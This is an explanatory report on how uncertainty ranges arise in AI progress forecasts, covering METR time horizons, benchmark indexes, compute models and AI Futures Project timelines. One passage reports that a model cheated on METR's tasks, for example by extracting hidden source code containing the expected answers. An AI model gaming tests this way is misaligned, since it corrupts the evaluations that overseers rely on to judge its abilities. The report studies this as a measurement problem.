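METR's 2026 test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

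METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, by Alexander Barry, gives the curve that turns these results into a horizon. In a slightly rearranged form, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The chance of success is one half when $t=h$, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make each system's results most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. The 80% horizon on the same curve is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

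Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A $\beta$ of 0.6 roughly reproduces the fit and gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task, a 40% chance on a 24-hour task, and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

METR uses a bootstrap to get the interval. It randomly samples task families from the 80 or so in the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks, all with replacement. It refits the curve to the resampled data and records the new horizon. METR repeats this many times and publishes a 95% interval from the resulting horizons, which is wider than the 80% intervals common in forecasts of arrival dates.

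Redrawing only the attempts would make the interval far too narrow, because attempts at the same task usually have the same result. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so a second attempt at those tasks adds almost no information. METR also redraws task families and tasks to estimate how much the horizon would change if it had written a different set of tasks of the same kind.

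### Why the upper side is longer

METR's January 2026 update gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480, and Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, from 170 to 729. (A correction in March lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%.) For Opus 4.6, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. Dividing as before shows the skew that remains on a log scale:

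| AI system | Lower end | Estimate | Upper end | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.6 min | 3.5 min | 6.9 min | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 min | 60 min | 106 min | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 117 min | 214 min | 480 min | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 min | 320 min | 729 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 h | 12 h | 66 h | 2.4 | 5.5 |
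| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 h | 16 h or more | 55 h | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are nearly balanced, but the upper side becomes longer with GPT-5 and much longer with Opus 4.6, because the suite has too few long tasks. Tasks that a system fails show where its ability ends, and the suite has plenty of tasks too hard for GPT-4. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so few failures remain to pull its curve down at long task lengths. A bootstrap draw that happens to miss some of those failures produces a flatter curve, which crosses 50% at a much longer task length.

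The formula for the 50% horizon also makes the range extend further above the estimate than below it. Suppose the results fix the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at 70 minutes, a length at which the suite has many tasks, but leave the steepness, $\beta$, uncertain. The 50% horizon is then 70 minutes times $4^{1/\beta}$, which is about 12 hours if $\beta$ is 0.6, 6.6 hours if it is 0.8, and 37 hours if it is 0.4. Starting from 0.6, raising $\beta$ by 0.2 therefore lowers the horizon by a factor of 1.8, while lowering $\beta$ by 0.2 raises the horizon by a factor of 3.2.

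METR's update supports the explanation. It raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The lower end moved less, from a factor of 2.6 below the estimate to a factor of 1.9 below. Even so, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimated lengths for the rest.

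A handful of tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of only 59 minutes, even though it succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. It had solved none of the tasks of two to four hours, and METR's suite then had just 14 tasks between one and four hours.

The task suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so an upper end of 55 or 66 hours comes entirely from the shape of the curve. METR warns that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It seems safest to read the interval for Opus 4.6 as "at least 5 hours" and treat the upper end as unknown. The Mythos figure also comes from METR's test of an early version, which Barry describes as notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April.

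### Choices that the bootstrap holds fixed

The bootstrap varies the tasks but keeps the scoring rules and the curve the same. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rules mattered more than the tasks. METR's June 2026 evaluation found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

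| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Discard the attempt | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count it as success | over 270 h | none given |

In the middle row, the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work, or 161 times the estimate, while the lower end is 5.5 times below it. Throwing out the cheating attempts had left several informative long tasks with no data. The estimate under the third rule is also far above the interval under the first, so a reader who saw only "5 to 40 hours" would not have known how much depended on the definition of failure. METR considered none of the three figures robust and relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. That may well be right, but because the conclusion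 relies partly on the trend, a forecaster can't count the model as new evidence for it.

Barry refitted the data for Opus 4.6 under alternative assumptions, which included curves with thicker tails, one steepness shared by all systems, and simple rolling averages. The highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was twice the lowest. When he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this only improved its record. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the standard logistic curve slope more gently, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

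Barry also dropped the tasks whose descriptions are public, which a developer might have trained on. Most systems' horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few AI research tasks in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

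He worried most about error in the task lengths. He found that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are probably those METR has overestimated most, which inflates the horizons of the best systems. To estimate the effect, he added extra noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, but he could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

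Most of these refits stay inside the published interval, but nearly all of them lower the 50% horizon. Removing both the public tasks and the noise lowers the estimates to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, barely above the interval's lower end. The interval still stretches mostly upward, so a forecaster who accepts both findings should lower the centre of the range and keep a long upper side. In contrast, the alternative curves often raise 80% horizons, in some cases doubling them.

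In October 2026, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They questioned the METR curve's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a given AI by the same amount. Their first model replaces this straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, that can only rise and has the same shape for all the systems. Their second model also gives each task its own hidden difficulty, which can differ from what its length suggests, and allows for similarity between tasks in the same family. It also accounts for repeated attempts agreeing more often than independent attempts would. In the data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

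Both models predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's curve with one shared steepness. The fitted spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new estimates differ most from METR's for six systems from around the time of GPT-4, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The curves for the strongest systems barely changed.

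The critique is compatible with exponential growth in horizons, but it matters for the slope. A trend that starts in 2023 begins in the flat region, where the horizon is most sensitive to the model. There could also be another flat or unusually steep stretch beyond 30 hours. Even if underlying ability kept growing steadily, horizons would grow much faster if difficulty levelled off there and stall if it rose faster. Neither METR's intervals nor a refit of the existing tasks can show which will happen.

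### Extending the line

An extrapolation combines uncertainty about today's level, the slope, the scatter of individual systems around the trend line, and whether the trend continues at all. The first three can be quantified. This example starts from the January estimate for Opus 4.5 and uses METR's doubling time since 2023, which was 131 days with a 95% interval from 107 to 161. It also assumes that 95% of new leading systems land within a factor of 1.5 of the line, which is an invented figure. The table gives the distance, in doublings, from the central forecast to each end of a 95% range.

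| Source of uncertainty | One year: below / above | Two years: below / above |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 0.9 / 1.2 | 0.9 / 1.2 |
| Slope | 0.5 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| Scatter | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| Combined | 1.2 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 1.8 |

The last row gives the square root of the sum of the squared distances on each side, which treats the three errors as independent. The central forecast after one year is 37 hours, with a range from 16 to about 100. After two years it is 255 hours, with a range from 90 to 900. The error in the level contributes most at first, but the error from the slope grows and matches it after almost two years. The range should probably be wider, because the errors in level and slope are not independent. If the suite overstates the abilities of the newest systems, both will be too high.

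The choice of starting year for the trend matters more than any row of that table. METR published doubling times for three windows:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Opus 4.5's 320 minutes after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1,600 hours |

The first and last forecasts both lie outside the 95% range of 90 to 900 hours around the middle one. The bootstrap misses this variation because it resamples tasks but keeps the list of models and the start date fixed. A later start date captures a recent change of pace sooner but leaves fewer models, so one unusually good or bad release can change the slope of the trend line. Since the data don't clearly favor one start date, a forecaster can give each a weight and mix the resulting distributions. The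 mix is likely to skew upward even on a log scale, because the fast forecast is 6.3 times the middle one, while the middle one is only 3.6 times the slow forecast.

Changing the tasks also changes the slope. Under METR's previous suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, with an interval from 129 to 211. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which shortened the doubling time to 131 days. That is just inside the old interval, but METR pointed out that the interval covers what an entirely new set of tasks might show, and most of the tasks were the same. The shift is therefore larger than its position inside the interval suggests.

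The hardest uncertainty to quantify is whether the trend will continue. In the original data, from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date). METR rejects a logistic curve, which would level off at a ceiling, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Suppose horizons were heading for a ceiling of 100 hours. At 320 minutes, growth would have slowed by only about 5%, lengthening the doubling time from 131 days to 138. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days is far too wide to detect that change. Yet two years later the horizon would be 73 hours, compared with 249 hours if the ceiling were 10,000 hours. A good fit so far is therefore weak evidence about the lower end of a long-range forecast, and the forecaster has to estimate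 the chance of a slowdown from other sources, as the models that turn horizons into arrival dates also do.

By then METR had largely outgrown the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which its February 2026 progress report called nearly saturated. In September, METR based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, too few for a useful bootstrap. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to a press account of the results relayed in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double about every 3.6 months. That pace would mean tenfold growth in a year, and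 it falls between METR's January figures for the two later windows. The new suite includes much longer tasks, which should shorten the upper side of the intervals if leading systems fail enough of them.

### Benchmark scores and capability indexes

Instead of converting results into human time, forecasters can extrapolate the scores themselves, usually along an S-curve, which is a straight line in log-odds. For example, in OpenAI's records of its own research work, its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and 46% by the autumn, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. That is a gain of 1.05 in log-odds, and repeating it gives 71%, then 87%, then 95%.

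If the next gain could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the last, the forecast of 71% has a range of 59% to 80%, which extends slightly further below the forecast than above it. This range covers only uncertainty about the size of the gain. It doesn't account for changes in which tasks staff gave the agents, which OpenAI cautioned may have occurred, according to iXBT. An S-curve for any one benchmark is also useful only for a limited time. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and after that the forecast no longer distinguishes a good system from a much better one.

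The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks. It uses item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each system is on a single scale, so new benchmarks can take over as old ones saturate. However, a point on the index has no everyday meaning. Epoch estimates that the best systems have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

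Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* converts points into hours using a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Fourteen points a year then means 2.8 doublings, or sevenfold growth, and 16.4 points means nearly tenfold growth. The rule is approximate, and 14 points would mean 11-fold growth if a doubling took four points, or fivefold growth if it took six. The upper value is 1.6 times the central one, and the central value is 1.4 times the lower one, so the conversion adds a little more upward skew.

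METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published an interval for a change of slope on a similar index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the findings. On Anthropic's capability index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The upper end is 1.5 times the estimate, and the estimate is 1.3 times the lower end. METR's overall judgement was a speed-up of about 2 times, with a wider range from 1.3 to 3. It had reasons to widen both sides. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and the earlier years may have been unusually slow. But further automation of research could speed up progress more than the index had yet shown.

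Here too, the estimate depends on which models are included. An earlier Anthropic document had put the speed-up at 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in capabilities with Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. The two readings imply very different forecasts, because a steeper slope would keep adding to capabilities after the initial jump. Outsiders can't easily check which is right, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

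Naam mainly objects to using any of these trends to measure real work. On his adjusted reading of company data, AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the capability index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap may arise because METR measures task length by timing skilled people who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Still, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years of progress at Epoch's rate. An interval around a benchmark trend covers only benchmark performance, so a forecaster predicting the automation of research has to add the uncertainty about real work separately.

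## How do compute forecasts and simulation models produce skewed ranges?

Compute forecasts start from what developers put into AI systems, such as money, chips and better algorithms, rather than from what the systems have achieved on tests. A forecaster multiplies the growth of these inputs, estimates how much a milestone would need, and works out when that much will be available.

### Multiplying uncertain growth rates

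Training compute is the money spent on a training run times the operations that a dollar buys. If spending starts at $S_0$ and grows at a yearly rate $g$, and operations per dollar start at $P_0$ and double every $h$ years, then compute after $t$ years is

$$C_t=S_0(1+g)^t\times P_0\,2^{t/h}$$

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 simulation of AI timelines, supplies some realistic ranges. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), lists its default 80% intervals as 34% to 91% a year for spending growth and 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year for algorithmic progress. For the price of computing, Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares two forecasts, in which prices halve every 2.5 or every 4.1 years. Treating those two as the ends of another 80% interval, ten years of growth looks like this:

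| Growth over ten years | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 19-fold | 110-fold | 660-fold |
| Operations per dollar | 5-fold | 9-fold | 16-fold |
| Training compute | 160-fold | 1,000-fold | 6,700-fold |
| Software efficiency | 130-fold | 20,000-fold | 3.2 million-fold |
| Effective compute | 93,000-fold | 21 million-fold | 4.6 billion-fold |

Multiplying the two low ends gives 100-fold growth in training compute, and multiplying the two high ends gives about 10,600-fold. This range is too wide for an 80% interval if the inputs are independent, because both would fall in their lowest tenth only 1% of the time. The combined range in the table comes from adding squared distances on a log scale, as in the time-horizon example. If an investment boom speeds up both spending and chip design, the wider range is closer to the truth. If higher spending raises chip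 prices, the two errors partly cancel and the range should be narrower than the one in the table.

The bottom row is symmetric on a log scale, with each end a factor of 220 from the median. In ordinary units it is heavily skewed upward. If the distribution is lognormal, the mean is about 7,000 times the median, and only about one outcome in fifty exceeds the mean. The mean depends on a few cases in which everything grows at top speed for a decade, which are the cases that physical and financial limits are most likely to rule out.

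### Ceilings cut the upper tail

Money, power, chips and data each limit the size of a training run, and the tightest limit decides. Growth exceeds a level $x$ only if the trend and every ceiling allow it. If $L_1, L_2,\dots$ are the growth that the trend and each ceiling would permit, and they are independent, then

$$P(C>x)=P(L_1>x)\times P(L_2>x)\times\cdots$$

Here are three invented ceilings on the ten-year growth of training compute, with the trend from the previous table:

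| Limit on growth | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | 160-fold | 1,000-fold | 6,700-fold |
| Power | 400-fold | 2,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Chips | 1,000-fold | 5,000-fold | 25,000-fold |
| Data | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |
| Tightest of the four | 130-fold | 570-fold | 2,000-fold |

Each ceiling's median is well above the trend's, but together the ceilings nearly halve the median forecast and cut the upper end by 70%. The lower end hardly changes because slow growth seldom reaches a ceiling. The trend's range was symmetric on a log scale, but the new range skews downward on that scale because its median is 4.4 times the lower end and its upper end is only 3.5 times the median. It still skews upward in ordinary units. A forecaster who compared only the ceilings' medians with the trend's would conclude that no ceiling limits growth and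 publish an upper end more than three times too high. These reductions would be smaller if the ceilings tended to rise and fall together, as they might if the same investors paid for power stations and chip factories.

In 2024 Epoch AI examined how power, chips, data and communication delays inside computing clusters could limit training runs in 2030. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, with power the tightest constraint. Forecasters can also cap spending directly. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, described below, limits spending on a single run to 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a cap that grows with that economy at about 3% a year.

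A ceiling helps set the upper end of a range but doesn't show how far below it the outcome will fall. In 2022 one team in FRI's forecasting tournament pointed out that an earlier spending trend would have raised the cost of the largest AI experiment to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' entire budgets. According to Hadshar, other arguments for low spending included a shortage of training text and an end to "easy money" in the industry. The tournament's superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median forecast of $35 million for the largest experiment by the end of 2024. Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. The team was right that the old trend could not last, but spending could grow much more slowly and still pass $35 million.

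### From input ranges to arrival dates

A forecaster who wants a date also needs to estimate how much compute the milestone requires, which is usually the least certain input. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this uncertainty by drawing a random value for each input, computing the arrival date those values imply, and repeating this thousands of times. The sorted dates form the predictive distribution.

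Suppose a milestone needs 7 orders of magnitude more effective compute than today, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 14, and that effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.1. Five draws might look like this, first with steady growth and then with growth that halves after year ten:

| Orders of magnitude needed | Growth per year | Arrival, steady growth | Arrival, slower after year ten |
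|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 5 | 0.8 | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 7 | 0.7 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 8 | 0.5 | 16 years | 22 years |
| 13 | 0.6 | 22 years | 33 years |

If both inputs are lognormal, a full simulation with steady growth has a median of 10 years and an 80% interval of 4.4 to 23 years. With the slowdown, the interval is 4.4 to 36 years. The slowdown affects only the draws that were already late, so it lengthens the upper tail without changing the median.

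Random draws also add some noise. With 1,000 draws, the share of dates that fall before the true 10% quantile will typically be off by about one percentage point. Hadshar averaged five runs of the Direct Approach for this reason. Three of about 50 runs gave results later than 2100, decades away from the others, and she left them out after Epoch's staff told her they were probably a glitch. More draws reduce this noise but don't correct bad or missing inputs.

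### Biological anchors and the Direct Approach

The AI Futures Project credits Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg with pioneering the use of the human brain to estimate how much compute advanced AI needs. Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, turned this approach into a full probability model in 2020. She used six biological anchors to build a distribution for the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. She then forecast hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when a developer could afford that much compute.

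Cotra's best guess gave an 8% chance that the compute required for transformative AI would be attainable by 2030, a 46% chance by 2050, and a 78% chance by 2100. The 80% interval therefore started soon after 2030 and extended past 2100. Her own median for transformative AI was 2050, and she revised it to 2040 in 2022.

In the same year, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers about prices, spending and efficiency into Cotra's model but kept Cotra's distribution for the compute required:

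| Inputs | Compute attainable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median for transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess (2020) | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| XPT, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| XPT, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| XPT, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Cotra and the XPT forecasters differed most on how fast spending would grow. Cotra started from a $1 billion run in 2025 and doubled the figure every two years until 2040, reaching about $180 billion. She worked backwards from what a company would pay for a transformative system. Many XPT forecasters instead applied a modest multiplier to current costs. The XPT medians started from $35 million in 2024 and doubled every 8.4 years, reaching about $130 million by 2040. By then, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 1,400.

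The Direct Approach kept Cotra's structure but replaced the biological anchors with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's training compute and its performance. It gave a median of 2036 and an 80% chance by 2100, so a fifth of the probability lay more than 64 years after the median. Hadshar repeated the experiment with this model:

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
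|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Spending on the largest run at the start | $60m | $35m | $60m |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median arrival | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Transformative AI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Same people's direct answer for 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

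The XPT ranges are much narrower than Epoch's, even though they are 90% intervals and Epoch's are 80% intervals. For the same degree of uncertainty, a 90% interval should be wider. FRI derived the XPT ranges from forecasts for particular years, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why did the forecasters' direct answers differ from the model?

A simulation's output may not match its users' opinion. In the last row of the table, the model run with superforecasters' own inputs gave a probability 14 times as high as the one they stated directly.

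Part of the gap comes from how the milestone was defined. Both the model and the survey were about "transformative AI", which the survey defined as a year in which world GDP exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 when asked instead about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply substitute for human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. They evidently thought such AI could arrive without explosive growth. But 53% is still about four times 13%, so the definition explains only about half of the gap, measured in ratios.

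The direct answers were also inconsistent. Superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although the chance can't be lower for a later deadline. Experts gave 16% and 10%. These inconsistencies suggest hurried answers and make small differences between the numbers meaningless, but they are too small to explain the gap between 53% and 3.75%.

The main reason is probably that the forecasters did not accept the rest of the model. The XPT had no question on how much compute transformative AI would need, so that input came from Epoch's distribution. With the superforecasters' central growth rates, spending and algorithms together advance by about 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, 3.5 times slower than the 0.63 under Epoch's defaults, and the median wait from 2023 grows from 13 years to 42. Even at that pace, the model gave a better-than-even chance of transformative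 AI by 2070, because Epoch's distribution puts much of its probability on compute requirements that could be met by then.

Suppose a forecaster gave the model some chance of being right and assumed that, if it was wrong, transformative AI would not arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' direct answer of 3.75% would then imply a 7% chance that the model is right, and the experts' answer of 16% would imply about 25%. This calculation is rough because it uses group medians, but it shows that the answers imply little trust in the model. Epoch itself did not present the model's output as its staff's overall view.

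The direct answers were not necessarily better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most, while experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. That is a poor record on short-term progress, but we can infer little from it about GDP in 2070. The XPT exercise does show that an interval from a simulation is conditional on the model, so a forecaster who doubts the model needs to widen or shift the interval before calling it a forecast.

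### Why "AI 2027" was set in 2027

A scenario has to put events on particular dates, even when the forecasts behind it span decades. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI transforming the world within a few years. While the team was writing it, Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid, AI-driven progress moved from 2027 to 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explained that they kept the original date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other team members, including Alexander, had medians between the later 2020s and the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had roughly a one-in-five chance of moving at least that fast.

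Many readers took 2027 as a prediction anyway, so Lifland and his co-authors added a note in November 2025 to correct them. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He accepted that a specific story is less likely to be true than a vague one.

A scenario written one step at a time can end even earlier than its author's most likely end date if the stage lengths are skewed. Suppose a scenario has three stages, each with a lognormal duration with a median of 8 months and a σ of 0.8. The most likely length of one stage is about 4 months, so a scenario that gives every stage its most likely length ends after about 13 months. The most likely total is about 22 months and the median total about 29, because at least one stage usually overruns. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their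 scenario one period at a time, but they described 2027 as the mode of the arrival date itself, so this effect may not have influenced their choice.

### The AI Futures Project's current model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the simulations behind "AI 2027" with a single model that predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than they had. Much of the difference came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate all coding. The model projects effective compute from spending, human labour and AI's own contribution to research. Its first major milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute was needed to reach that milestone.

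By April 2026, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needed, from three years of work to one. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that these changes and newer data moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

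In August the AI Futures Project added two ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The other, which the group trusts most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kwa had suggested something similar in his February METR note, arguing that even rough estimates of uplift would give much narrower intervals than time horizons do.

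In a simplified version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is $U_0$ today, the automated coder corresponds to $U_{AC}$, and the doubling time is $D$, the wait is

$$T=D\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the automated coder's, and a doubling time of 5 months. Changing one input at a time shows where the skew comes from:

| Inputs | Wait from August 2026 | Arrival |
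|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| Automated coder needs 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |

The value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The value of 1.04 is roughly the lowest Kokotajlo considered plausible, based on a METR study whose participants probably benefited less from AI than typical programmers. An uplift of 4 brings the date forward by 8 months, while an uplift of 1.04 delays it by 23 months, because it means that AI has barely started to help and almost nine doublings remain instead of four.

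The full model runs all three methods, and each author weights them. The methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The authors mostly avoided looking at results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that they might still have favoured inputs that supported their existing views.

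They then adjusted the output by hand. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Lifland's co-author Brendan Halstead thought this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The second change moves his 90% quantile from about 2035 to an unspecified later date. He also capped the next stage at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of the simulations, because the model left out AI's effect on chip design and production. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out regulation and voluntary pauses.

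### What a surprising measurement does to the range

By November the forecasters had changed their minds. METR had attributed perhaps 80% of the roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

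In response, they kept the input distributions but discarded every simulated future that did not match the new estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher then fell to February 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because this ruled out some of the futures with the fastest recent growth.

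Filtering is a sound way to learn from evidence if the model is right, but here it relied on the model's weakest part. Fewer than 400 of the 10,000 simulated futures would have reached the 1.7-fold speed-up, and their dates depend on the far tails of the input distributions, which nobody can estimate well. The speed-up is also uncertain. If AI accounted for 80% of it on a log scale, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 puts AI's part between 1.2 and 2.4, so a filter centred on 1.7 alone would give too narrow a range. A search for reasons why the August model had been wrong reached no firm conclusion.

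Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extended the recent trend in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which experiments to run, and gave July or September 2027. Another extrapolated the productivity gains that staff report and gave mid-2028. The spread between methods is about a year, but it isn't an 80% interval, because all the methods rely on recent data from a few companies and could be wrong in the same direction.

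The published forecasts changed as follows:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated coder, April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, before November 2026 | even odds before 2029 | about 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, November 2026 | probably 2027 | 2027 |

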